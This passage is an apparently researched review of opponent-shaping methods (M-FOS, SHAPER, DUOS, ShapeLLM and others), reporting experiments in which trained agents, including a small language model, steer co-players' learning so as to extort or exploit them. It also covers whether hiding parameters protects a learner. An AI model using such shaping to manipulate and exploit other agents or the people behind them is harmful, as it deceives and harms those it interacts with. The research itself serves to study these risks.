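Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against three other learners: the naive learner, LOLA, and M-MAML, a baseline they designed. M-MAML learns a good starting policy in advance, usually close to tit-for-tat, and then takes plain gradient steps during the trial.

The paper's main results are from the better of the two optimisers for each pairing. The table shows results for each optimiser separately, with M-FOS's average reward per round first and the co-player's second.

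| Co-player | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

The naive learner scored −2.14, which is worse than it would have done by defecting in every round, since a player that always defects never gets less than −2. The players' payoffs differ only in rounds where one cooperates and the other defects, so the gap of 1.63 between their scores means that M-FOS defected against a cooperating learner in at least 54% of rounds. The other payoffs imply that the learner cooperated in about 95% of all rounds.

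M-FOS did this by playing tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternating between defection and extortion. When M-FOS switched to defection, the learner's best reply was to defect too, but a single gradient step was not enough to make it do so. By the time the learner's cooperation had fallen noticeably, M-FOS had switched back to extortion.

A LOLA agent averaged only −1.30 against the same naive learner, even though it had an exact model of how the learner would update. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because LOLA looks only one step ahead. Lee and colleagues reproduced the M-FOS result in two runs, in which M-FOS averaged about −0.475 and the learner about −2.175.

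To test whether M-FOS depended on the learner being slow, Lu and colleagues built a co-player that sees the policy M-FOS is about to use and takes a thousand gradient steps to find its best response before the episode begins. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 against it. M-FOS learned a policy close to the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson described in 2012, which Lu and colleagues believe no learning algorithm had discovered before. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, this policy responds to defection with defection and usually responds to cooperation with cooperation. Seeing the policy in advance did not protect the co-player, because its best response was still to cooperate every time.

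The LOLA result is less robust. With PPO, M-FOS and LOLA both ended up near full cooperation, and M-FOS did very slightly worse. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm. LOLA is therefore exploitable, but a shaper trained by a standard method can miss the weakness. With the genetic algorithm, M-FOS scored higher than mutual cooperation would have against all three other learners, so that broader claim does not depend on picking the better optimiser for each pairing.

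M-FOS exploits its co-players because it is trained to maximize only its own reward. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that when M-FOS was trained to maximize the average reward of both players, it steered every co-player it was tested with to full mutual cooperation.

### Matching pennies and Chicken

In matching pennies, M-FOS trained with PPO won an average of 0.20 points per round from the naive learner, equivalent to winning 60% of rounds. It won 0.19 from LOLA and 0.22 from M-MAML. When trained with a genetic algorithm, it won between 0.10 and 0.17. Two M-FOS agents playing each other drew.

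The game is zero-sum, so M-FOS's gains came at the co-player's expense. M-FOS kept moving the naive learner's policy in a cycle and stayed one step ahead of it. Against the same learner, LOLA converged towards random play, which kept it from being exploited but won it almost nothing.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100. M-FOS averaged 0.97 against the naive learner, close to the maximum of 1, by getting the learner to swerve almost every time.

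M-FOS lost to LOLA, averaging −0.94 while LOLA averaged about 0.9. LOLA tends to go straight with high probability after a single update, whatever its co-player does. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96. M-FOS started each trial with a random policy, so it could not influence LOLA's first update. Once LOLA was going straight, M-FOS could only swerve or crash.

Lu and colleagues then let M-FOS learn its starting policy too. M-FOS averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. The two payoffs sum to less than zero only in a crash, so these scores imply that about one round in 200 ended in a crash and M-FOS won nearly all the others.

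M-FOS could observe LOLA's complete policy in both versions of this experiment. In the first version, that information did not help because LOLA had committed to a policy before M-FOS could act on it. The result changed in the second version, where M-FOS could influence the first update.

### What M-FOS could see

Lu and colleagues define the meta-game as partially observable because they do not assume full access to the opponent's parameters. But in the matrix games, they let M-FOS observe the full state, which is both players' policies from the previous episode. All the results above come from this setup.

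Later descriptions can easily give the impression that the opponent's parameters were hidden. The Cooperative AI Foundation writes that M-FOS "merely requires black-box access to the opponent policy". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) accurately says that M-FOS needs no white-box access to the opponent's learning rule, and also notes that both agents' current policies form the meta-game's state. A learner can hide its learning rule without hiding its parameters, and the matrix-game experiments tested only a hidden learning rule.

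In the Coin Game, a policy is a neural network, and Lu and colleagues explain in a talk on the method that feeding whole policies in and out of the meta-policy does not scale. They instead gave the meta-policy a record of play in the previous episode. The meta-policy then outputs a short list of numbers, called a conditioning vector, which a second network uses as an extra input while it plays the next episode. The second network's memory resets after each episode, but the meta-policy's lasts for the whole trial, so it can track how the co-player changes.

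In this version, M-FOS observed the state of the game and both players' rewards, according to Lee and colleagues. It did not observe the co-player's parameters.

| Information about the co-player | Matrix games | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | Read in full | Hidden |
| Learning rule | Not given | Not given |
| Rewards | Not given | Seen |
| Actions | Not needed, since M-FOS read the policy | Seen through the state of the game |
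| Practice against the same kind of learner | Yes | Yes |

None of these experiments hid both the co-player's parameters and its rewards. In the Coin Game, seeing the rewards probably added little information, because anyone who knows the rules and watches the board can work them out, unless the co-player has unusual preferences.

M-FOS also had access to more play than an outsider normally would. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* that M-FOS averages information across the whole batch of parallel games from which the co-player learns. In principle this is an advantage, because a company whose software took part in only some of the games a rival's software learns from would have no information about the rest. When Khan and colleagues removed the averaging, M-FOS learned more slowly in the prisoner's dilemma but about equally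 well in matching pennies, so the advantage may be small in simple games.

### How much the parameters mattered in the matrix games

In the prisoner's dilemma, reading the co-player's parameters may not have helped a shaper much, since it can estimate the five probabilities by counting moves. A hundred observations of the co-player's move after a given outcome would usually give the corresponding probability to within 0.1.

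Counting moves gives the shaper only a limited estimate of the co-player's policy. If both players nearly always cooperate, the shaper learns almost nothing about how the co-player responds to mutual defection, and the co-player changes its policy after every episode. M-FOS times its switches by how cooperative the co-player has become, so errors in these estimates could make it switch at the wrong moment. Reading the full policy also meant that the meta-policy needed no memory, since the co-players' updates depended only on the two current policies. Lu and colleagues did not measure how much worse M-FOS would do in these games if it had to work from observed play. Lee and colleagues later built a version that reads past moves instead of the co-player's policy.

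There is some evidence that practice against a type of learner mattered more than access to its parameters. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS had trained only against naive learners but could read every opponent's policy, or an approximation of it if the opponent had a longer memory. Mutual defection gave each player 1 per round and mutual cooperation gave each 3. M-FOS averaged 3.88 against the naive learner, which got 1.08. Against a LOLA agent that modelled its opponents from their actions, M-FOS averaged only 1.66, and the LOLA agent got 1.53. M-FOS did better against Reciprocator, averaging 2.61 to Reciprocator's 1.55, so some of its skill carried over. In their talk, Lu and colleagues leave open whether M-FOS can learn to generalise to different opponents.

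### The Coin Game result

The Coin Game experiment bears most directly on whether hiding a learner's parameters protects it, because M-FOS could not read the co-player's parameters there. The co-player was a naive learner, a neural network trained with PPO. Each trial consisted of 16 episodes of 16 moves.

| Pairing | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and PPO learner | 44.26 | −24.62 |
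| Two PPO learners | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Two M-FOS agents | 20.56 | 20.56 |

The PPO learner did about 29 points worse against M-FOS than against another PPO learner. Over the trial, it also became more likely to pick up coins of its own colour, which is the cooperative behaviour in this game. M-FOS benefited from that cooperation but did not fully reciprocate.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS and the PPO learner scored 19.64 combined. That is more than the 8.50 of two PPO learners but less than half the 41.12 of two M-FOS agents, and the learner's own score was far below zero. These scores do not support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that M-FOS guides the learner towards socially optimal cooperation. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment, M-FOS earned more than Lu and colleagues had reported, although only two of the three runs passed their check.

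This is direct evidence that a shaper can exploit a learner without reading its parameters or being told its learning rule. But it is unclear how much of the gain came from shaping. Khan and colleagues call these results "very preliminary". They also found that simple strategies can do well in the Coin Game, because the board often reveals past moves and an experienced player can reach the coins before a beginner.

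The matrix games are strong evidence that a shaper needs no model of the co-player's learning rule, as long as it can practise against that rule. The paper's only evidence that a shaper can also do without the co-player's parameters comes from the Coin Game, where M-FOS faced one kind of learner and could observe its rewards.

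## Can an agent shape a learner from its own observations alone?

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, M-FOS either read the co-player's policy or saw its rewards. Several other shapers do neither. Once trained, they act only on what an ordinary player sees during the game.

### A fixed policy that shapes

The simplest of these shapers, from *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), has almost no memory. It follows a fixed policy of five probabilities, the same form as tit-for-tat. The paper searches for the probabilities that earn the shaper the most over the whole time a co-player is learning.

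The search has two loops. In the inner loop, a naive learner starts from a random policy and takes 50 gradient steps while the shaper's policy stays fixed. In the outer loop, the shaper adjusts its five numbers to increase its total reward over those 50 steps. It does this 10,000 times.

Balaguer and colleagues made the outer adjustment in two ways. One version differentiates through all 50 of the learner's updates, so it needs the learner's parameters and learning rule, as LOLA does. The other uses evolution strategies, a method that needs only the shaper's own total reward. It adds random noise ε to the shaper's parameters, runs the whole inner loop with the altered parameters, and records the total reward R. After N = 256 such runs, it moves the parameters in the direction

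(1/N) · Σ εᵢRᵢ

so the changes that earned the most have the most influence.

In both versions, the shaper matched the best simple strategy in 11 of 12 games with two players and two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, it clearly beat every simple strategy, including tit-for-tat. A shaper that sees only its own rewards can therefore find a good fixed policy, at least when it can practise against the learner thousands of times.

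Balaguer and colleagues also tested the approach on people, whose parameters nobody can read. In their game, four players each receive an endowment and choose how much of it to pay into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a fifth agent divides it among the players. If this agent divides the fund equally, a player who pays in one unit gets back only 0.4 units, so each player does best by paying nothing.

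Balaguer and colleagues trained the fifth agent on simulated learners, with full access to their internals, to maximise the players' average income. The agent then divided the fund for groups of people over ten rounds, and they earned more than groups under several standard rules. This suggests that a shaper trained with access to learners' internals can still work on learners whose internals it can't see. The result is weaker evidence of shaping, because a well-designed rule could also raise contributions from people who understand the incentives immediately. The researchers also had to discard 39% of the responses because so many people dropped out.

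### Adding memory

A fixed policy can work in the prisoner's dilemma because the best response to some extortion strategies is to cooperate. In matching pennies, a learner can always average 0 by choosing heads or tails at random, so once the learner has found its best response to a fixed policy, the shaper averages at most 0. To keep winning, the shaper has to change its play as the learner changes, which requires memory.

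Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information that a shaper can remember. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, and a player needs it to answer defection with defection. Context is what happened in earlier episodes of the same trial, which reveals how the co-player's policy is changing and therefore something about its learning rule and rewards.

Their method, SHAPER, captures both with one recurrent network, a neural network whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. In each round, the network takes its latest observation and previous state and returns an action. The state carries over between episodes and resets only when a trial ends, so anything earlier in the trial can affect the current move. M-FOS splits this work between two networks.

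Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER with evolution strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, they tested 1,000 variants of the network in each of 5,000 generations. Each trial had 100 episodes of 100 rounds. They then fixed the trained network's parameters and tested it against naive learners, which started with new random policies and used PPO to adjust their five probabilities. The table gives average rewards per round, with the shaper's first.

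| Shaper | What it remembers | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | History and context | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| M-FOS | History and context | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | The last round | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| None (two naive learners) | The last round | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

Judging by its scores in the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER defected against a cooperating learner in at least about 90% of rounds. In matching pennies, it won about 95% of rounds, although the learner could have protected itself completely by playing randomly.

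The M-FOS row suggests that M-FOS had gained little from reading the learner's policy, since it exploited the learner about as heavily without it. In this experiment, Khan and colleagues gave M-FOS only a record of play, and it scored −0.6 while the learner scored −2.3. When Lu and colleagues gave it the learner's full policy, the scores were −0.51 and −2.14, though the games and learners differed somewhat between the two sets of experiments.

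Like M-FOS, SHAPER averages information over all the parallel games the learner learns from, which an outsider could not do. But removing this step made no significant difference to SHAPER in either matrix game, so these results probably don't depend on the averaging.

### What the shaper gets from its memory

Khan and colleagues tested whether SHAPER uses context by having the learner stop updating after the second episode of a prisoner's dilemma trial. From then on, the shaper could no longer change the learner's policy and could do best by exploiting it. SHAPER had never been trained against such a learner.

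SHAPER averaged −0.8 per round and the learner −2.0. Without context, SHAPER averaged −1.25 and the learner −1.75. SHAPER switched to constant defection if the learner had stopped at a cooperative policy, and also defected if the learner had stopped at a defecting one. The version without context kept teaching. SHAPER could therefore detect from play alone that the learner's hidden learning rule had changed.

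Context from earlier episodes matters less when episodes are long. In matching pennies with two rounds per episode, SHAPER won 0.5 points per round when it kept its memory between episodes, but nothing when Khan and colleagues reset its memory after each one. With 100 rounds per episode, it won 0.5 points per round either way. A long episode gives the shaper enough time to work out the learner's current policy from scratch.

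### Problems with the Coin Game

The Coin Game seems to offer a harder test because its policies are neural networks, but Khan and colleagues found two problems with it.

An experienced shaper can collect every coin before a new learner reaches it. The learner then gets too little reward to learn anything, so its low score is little evidence of shaping. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by changing the learner's view of the board so that the learner always appeared in the centre. They also recommend a control in which a fully trained naive learner takes the shaper's place.

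| First player | Its reward per episode | New learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 |
| SHAPER | 4.63 | −3.35 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 3.13 | 2.27 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Fully trained naive learner | 0.70 | −0.30 |

SHAPER earned far more than the control, so experience alone does not explain its result. M-FOS barely beat the control when trained with PPO, the optimiser used for its original Coin Game result. The original experiment had no such control, so its result is weaker evidence that M-FOS can shape a learner whose parameters are hidden.

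The other problem is that the Good Shepherd did at least as well as SHAPER without any memory of past moves. Past moves can often be inferred from the board. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, they have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, so one was taking the other's colour. A high score in the Coin Game therefore does not show that a shaper has followed a learner's changes over time.

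### When both players gain

Khan and colleagues also used a larger game, "IPD in the Matrix", which puts the prisoner's dilemma on an eight-by-eight grid. Players collect Cooperate and Defect coins, and either can then fire a beam at the other to start an interaction. Each player's mix of coins sets its probability of cooperating. Players see only part of the grid and their own coins, but an interaction briefly reveals what the other was holding.

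Two naive learners that trained together each earned 5.56 per episode. When SHAPER played a naive learner, SHAPER earned 22.44 and the learner 21.49. The other shapers also made both players better off, and the learner often gained more than the shaper did. The Good Shepherd, for example, averaged 16.16 and its learner 24.35.

SHAPER got this result largely by controlling what the learner could experience. In the first 20 or so episodes of a trial, it picked up almost all the coins, especially the Defect coins. This left the learner with mostly Cooperate coins. The learner found that interactions with them gave high rewards and kept collecting them. By the end, about 60% of the learner's coins were Cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for learners without a shaper.

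Reaching the coins first can therefore deprive a learner of coins in the Coin Game but teach it to cooperate in this game. SHAPER maximised only its own reward in both games, and whether the learner benefited depended on the game.

The same shapers, all trained only against naive learners, had mixed results when they played one another. SHAPER earned 28.61 against the Good Shepherd, which earned 20.23, and both did better than they had against a naive learner. But SHAPER earned only 7.32 against M-FOS, which earned 5.08, and two copies of the Good Shepherd earned nothing.

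### Training a similar shaper with policy gradients

Evolution strategies learn only from the total reward of a whole trial. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* introduces COALA-PG, which can credit individual actions because it trains a SHAPER-like network with a policy gradient. COALA-PG also corrects the excess weight that M-FOS gives to the current episode. If the co-player learns from B parallel games, averaging the rewards across games divides an action's effect on its own game by B, and COALA-PG applies the same scaling.

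In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained with COALA-PG first steered naive learners towards cooperation, then exploited them near the end of the trial. The same network trained with the M-FOS formula defected from the start and earned less. The COALA-PG agent also learned to cooperate with other shapers when its training included both shapers and naive learners. It had to infer from each opponent's play whether that opponent was a shaper or a naive learner.

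As with SHAPER, the effect on the learner depended on the game. In CleanUp-lite, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and each player would rather pick apples while the other cleans. COALA-PG got naive learners to clean more than it did, but those learners still earned more than they did with the other shaping methods in the comparison.

An agent can shape a co-player even when the co-player's parameters are fixed. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to adapt to unfamiliar opponents within a single game, using only the history of play, and then froze its parameters. A new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by exploiting that adaptation.

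### A learned rule for changing the policy

SHAPER and COALA-PG keep their policy and their way of adapting it in the same network. DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), by Lee and colleagues, uses a small network to play the game and a second network, the update rule, to change the first after every match.

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS repeats these steps:

1. Play a match of 20 rounds with the current policy.
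2. For each of the five situations (the first move and the four possible outcomes of the previous round), calculate how often it arose, how often the opponent cooperated in it, and DUOS's own average reward.
3. Feed these figures to the update rule, along with DUOS's own probabilities of cooperating and its own payoff table.
4. For each situation, add the rule's output, a number between −1 and 1, to the log-odds of cooperating.

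The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% probability of cooperating to 73%, so DUOS can change its policy considerably over a few matches. The rule's memory lasts for the whole series of matches, so the rule has context from earlier matches as well as a summary of the latest one.

Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise DUOS's average reward over series of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy. In the first stage, 40% of the training weight went to naive learners, 40% to copies of DUOS, and the rest to opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Later training added opponents that had learned to exploit DUOS.

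DUOS has no access to its opponent's policy, parameters, rewards or learning rule when deployed. But its training used the opponent's policy, because the program calculated DUOS's expected reward exactly from both players' policies.

### What DUOS did to a naive learner

Lee and colleagues then had DUOS play series of 50 matches against a naive learner. Both players began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over the whole series, DUOS averaged 3.96 points per round and the learner 0.90. The learner would have been guaranteed at least 1 point per round by always defecting.

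To test whether a fixed strategy could have produced the same cooperation, Lee and colleagues took DUOS's final policy from each series and replayed the series with that policy fixed from the first match. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds in the last match, and DUOS's reward in that match fell from 4.39 to 1.37. The cooperation therefore came from the way DUOS changed its policy over time, which is good evidence of shaping. This also distinguishes DUOS from the Good Shepherd, which uses a single fixed policy.

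Two copies of DUOS playing each other cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a series and in 99.8% near the end, so DUOS does not exploit every opponent. Copies from different training runs followed similar paths, so the cooperation does not depend on the two players having identical rules.

### Learners that differ from those in training

The naive learner in these tests also learned faster than any that DUOS had trained against. Its step size was 25, compared with 3 in the first stage of training and between 1 and 10 later. Hiding this step size from DUOS still did not protect the learner.

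M-FOS still won after a similar change in matching pennies. It trained against a learner with one-tenth the step size of the one it faced in Lee and colleagues' tournament. M-FOS won about 0.19 points per round from the slower learner and 0.47 from the faster one. The two tests differ in other ways, and M-FOS had access to the learner's policy, but there is no sign that the unfamiliar speed helped the learner.

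A learner may be better protected if its learning rule differs from the one the shaper trained against. Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of SHAPER against learners that used PPO. In matching pennies, it averaged more than 0.7 per round when they checked its training, but in the tournament it won only 0.13 from the naive learner, which takes exact gradient steps. This suggests SHAPER had learned to exploit something specific to PPO learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, SHAPER still exploited the naive learner, averaging 3.53 to the learner's 1.57.

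Lee and colleagues also used the DUOS rule they had trained on the prisoner's dilemma in Chicken, without further training. In their version of Chicken, both players get 3 if they both swerve, and if only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. DUOS averaged 3.51 against the naive learner, which averaged 1.74. A shaper may therefore not need to train on the exact game in which it will meet the learner.

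### Does reading the policy improve the score?

The tournament compared methods with very different access to information about their opponents. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM* are versions of LOLA and POLA that fit a model to the opponent's moves. M-FOS-H is a version of M-FOS that observes the moves of the last match instead of the opponent's policy. Reciprocator adds an extra reward that depends on its opponent's returns.

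Each mean score in the table covers all opponents except copies of the same method. A dash means the method did not play that pairing or game.

| Method | Information about the opponent during the tournament | Prisoner's dilemma, mean | Prisoner's dilemma, against naive learner | Matching pennies, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Moves, match by match | 2.18 | 3.96 | 0.07 |
| LOLA-OM | Moves, payoffs, assumed learning rule | 1.96 | 2.90 | −0.08 |
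| SHAPER | Moves in every round so far | 1.94 | 3.53 | 0.12 |
| M-FOS | Policy | 1.91 | 3.88 | 0.01 |
| POLA-OM* | Moves, payoffs, assumed learning rule | 1.79 | 3.75 | 0.03 |
| M-FOS-H | Moves in the last match | 1.73 | 3.13 | 0.04 |
| Reciprocator | Policy, payoffs, practice matches | 1.64 | 1.08 | – |
| Naive learner | Policy | 1.64 | – | −0.20 |
| COALA-PG | Moves in every round so far | 1.54 | 2.02 | – |

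Methods that read the opponent's policy did not consistently do better than those that didn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS, Reciprocator and the naive learner, which read it, came fourth, seventh and eighth out of nine. DUOS came first and SHAPER third without reading it, but COALA-PG, which had the same kind of information as SHAPER, came last. SHAPER and DUOS also took the first two places in matching pennies.

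Access to the learner's policy was more useful against the naive learner in matching pennies, where M-FOS won 0.47 points per round and DUOS won 0.19. But M-FOS-H won 0.40 without that access, so most of M-FOS's advantage over DUOS must have another cause.

DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings in the prisoner's dilemma, beating only Reciprocator and the naive learner. Its mean score was still high because it earned a lot against the naive learner and did reasonably well in several pairings that it narrowly lost.

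### Why the tournament is not a controlled comparison

The entrants differ in their training as well as in their access to information. DUOS trained against copies of itself, fixed strategies and exploiters as well as naive learners, while M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG trained only against naive learners. DUOS's lead over them could come from its more varied training. LOLA-OM, POLA-OM*, Reciprocator and the naive learner had no training before the tournament.

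Some entries may also be weaker than the methods they represent. SHAPER narrowly failed the check that Lee and colleagues had set for it in the prisoner's dilemma. COALA-PG has no published code, so they reimplemented it. Their version exploited naive learners as the original did, but it did not reproduce the original's cooperation with other shapers. They left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because they could not reproduce the original results.

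Mean scores also depend on which other agents are playing. In Chicken, DUOS ranked first with an average of 1.81 before SHAPER joined, and third with 1.52 afterwards. SHAPER and M-FOS both kept going straight, and DUOS usually crashed into them instead of yielding.

Comparing M-FOS with M-FOS-H, which cannot see the learner's policy, comes closest to a controlled test of hiding that policy. Lee and colleagues trained both against the same naive learner, with the same number of updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner averaged 1.08 points per round against M-FOS and 1.83 against M-FOS-H, so hiding its policy raised its score by 0.75 points per round. M-FOS-H still earned 1.30 points per round more than the learner.

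Even this pair is not perfectly matched, because DUOS has context and M-FOS-H does not. M-FOS-H observes only 20 rounds at a time and discards them after each match, so it must work from rough estimates of the learner's probabilities. DUOS held the learner to 0.90 without access to its policy. Concealment reduced the harm from M-FOS, but a shaper with a better memory and different training did at least as much harm without the hidden information.

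### Where DUOS did not shape

DUOS did not learn to shape in the Coin Game. The game has too many situations for the rule to adjust each one separately, so Lee and colleagues had it sort moves into nine groups by the colour of the coin each player last picked up. For each group, the rule chooses a multiplier between −1 and 1 that scales an ordinary learning step.

After training, all the multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00. This made DUOS almost identical to REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that ignores what the opponent learns. DUOS came third of five. It beat the naive learner by 0.23 to −0.22 points per step through ordinary learning rather than shaping.

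Lee and colleagues think the likely cause is the form of the rule, which can only rescale an ordinary learner's steps. A lack of information is a less likely cause, because SHAPER came first in the same tournament using only its own observations, ahead of M-FOS, which could also observe its opponent's rewards. But SHAPER's lead is not clear evidence of shaping either, because Lee and colleagues did not run the control that Khan and colleagues recommend, which uses a fully trained naive learner.

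## Can language-model agents be shaped this way?

The co-players so far have mostly been tables of probabilities or small neural networks. A language model can learn from playing against other agents in two ways. Its developer can train it on the results, which changes its weights, the parameters of its network. It can also adapt to its context window, the text it reads before each move, which holds its instructions and the record of play. For example, it may start defecting after reading that its partner defected five times in a row, even though its weights have not changed.

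### Learning by changing weights

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether one language model can steer another's weight updates. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters. One copy was a naive learner, and the other was a shaper trained with their method, ShapeLLM.

Earlier shaping methods don't transfer directly to such models. LOLA needs second derivatives, which are too expensive at this size, and SHAPER keeps its memory in the internal state of a recurrent network, which a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) doesn't have. ShapeLLM puts the memory in the shaper's prompt instead. From the third round of a trial onwards, the prompt contains:

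- the two actions, each named by a letter, and both players' payoffs;
- both players' moves in the last round;
- a count of how often each of the four possible outcomes has occurred so far in the trial.

The counts take up almost no extra space as the trial goes on. They carry over from one episode to the next, so they provide some evidence of how the co-player is changing. The shaper sees neither the co-player's weights nor its learning rule, though the prompt includes the co-player's payoffs.

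The naive learner's prompt contains only the payoffs and the last round. The learner therefore sees only five prompts in a game, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, so its policy reduces to five probabilities, as the small learners' policies do. Hiding its two billion parameters conceals very little in this setting. Because the prompt leaves out earlier rounds, the naive learner can learn about the shaper's long-run behaviour only through changes to its own weights.

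Each trial has five episodes of 20 rounds. As in M-FOS, the co-player updates after every episode and the shaper updates only after the whole trial. Here the co-player updates with PPO. Both models must output a single letter, and any other output is scored one point below the worst payoff in the game.

The table shows average rewards per round after training. The last two games test whether a shaper can bring about cooperation.

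| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, these scores mean that the shaper defected against a cooperating co-player in at least 96% of rounds. This goes beyond extortion, because the co-player would have scored more by defecting, which guarantees at least 1 point per round. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. By then the co-player probably defected too rarely to learn that defecting scored higher.

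In this version of Chicken, both players get 2 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 5. Two naive learners always ended up with one swerving and the other going straight, but which one swerved varied between runs. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and the co-player then learned to swerve.

The matching-pennies result is harder to interpret. The shaper won more than 99% of rounds, with heads and tails about equally common, so the co-player's moves must have been predictable from the last round and the counts. But Garcia Segura and colleagues had cut the naive learner's step size to a tenth of its usual value in this game, because two learners with the usual value settled into fixed patterns instead of playing randomly. The shaper's step size was more than twice the reduced one, so some of its lead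 may come from learning faster.

### Steering towards cooperation

In the stag hunt, two hunters each get 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare. With a shaper, every pair settled on stag, although the shaper was maximising only its own reward.

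For the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's incentives. They raised its payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the co-player's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then taught the co-player to cooperate and kept cooperating itself. The researchers had also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but in that game the equilibrium is for the shaper to cooperate while the co-player defects.

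### Did the co-player start afresh in each trial?

M-FOS and SHAPER faced a fresh learner in every trial, so they could practise on many learners before the one used for evaluation. ShapeLLM's co-player almost certainly kept its weights from one trial to the next. One co-player cooperated on only 12% of first moves before training and in at least 97% of rounds afterwards. If it had started again each trial, it would have had only five updates, with a step size of about one millionth, which is too little learning to explain that change.

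So the shaper had no separate practice period and learned to steer this co-player while already steering it. That is closer to what a rival could do to a deployed model. But the scores come from one pair of models at the end of a long shared history, and they do not show that a trained shaper could steer a learner it had never interacted with.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tried different co-players but trained a new shaper for each. They varied the co-players by changing the letters that named the actions, which was enough to give the same model different starting tendencies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shapers averaged between 3.95 and 3.99 against three of these co-players, which scored at most 0.07.

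The untrained model was also easy to exploit. With two of the three pairs of letters, it cooperated more than half the time even after the other player defected. An agent that always defected would have earned more than 2.7 points per round against it. In the main experiment, two naive learners still ended in mutual defection, so a shaper has to stop its co-player from learning to defect as well as encourage it to cooperate.

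The researchers also adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and co-player. For the three co-players in the prisoner's dilemma, the setting that limits how far one update can change the shaper's behaviour ranged from 0.0001 to 0.2. With the default settings, results varied widely between runs. Finding good settings takes several attempts, each of which needs a learner to test them on, and a rival that faces a single real learner may get only one attempt.

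Changing the prompt had a modest effect once the settings suited the new prompt. When the prompt gave the payoffs as a table, the shaper averaged 3.50 and the co-player 0.53. When it listed the actions in reverse order, both models began by cooperating in about 99% of rounds, and in some runs neither tried anything else. After the researchers added a temporary reward for exploring, the shaper averaged 3.99.

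### Is the extra information enough?

The shaper sees more than its co-player does, so it might win for that reason alone. To check this, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two naive learners together and gave one of them the running counts of outcomes. Both learners updated after every episode, when the counts also reset to zero.

The counts gave the better-informed learner no advantage in matching pennies or in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players still averaged 1.00. In Chicken, it averaged 2.60 to the other learner's 1.38, but the two models also had different starting tendencies. When the researchers changed the other learner's letters, the better-informed learner lost every run, averaging 1.00 to the other's 3.00. ShapeLLM averaged 2.95 or more against each of its Chicken co-players, including the one with the changed letters.

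The control shows that information about the current episode is not enough to shape a co-player. The shaper also has memory across episodes and a longer planning horizon. The better-informed learner had neither, so the control does not separate their effects.

The experiments in the October 2025 version of the paper cover one small model, single-letter moves and games with two actions per player. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would shape others better or resist shaping better, and whether conversation would strengthen or weaken the effect. The co-player in their experiments also had an unusually short memory. A model with access to the whole history might stop cooperating with a constant defector without any update to its weights.

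### Learning from the context window

That kind of adaptation can be a weakness. Weis and colleagues traced how the adaptation arises and how another agent learns to extort an agent that adapts this way. They used small recurrent networks with 128 units, not language models. Like language models, though, these networks take in the whole record of a game and can adapt to it while their weights stay fixed.

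The researchers first trained an agent in 100-round games against co-players that each had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. They did not tell the agent which co-player it faced, but it learned to work this out from the moves during a game, and soon settled on the best response to each of several test strategies.

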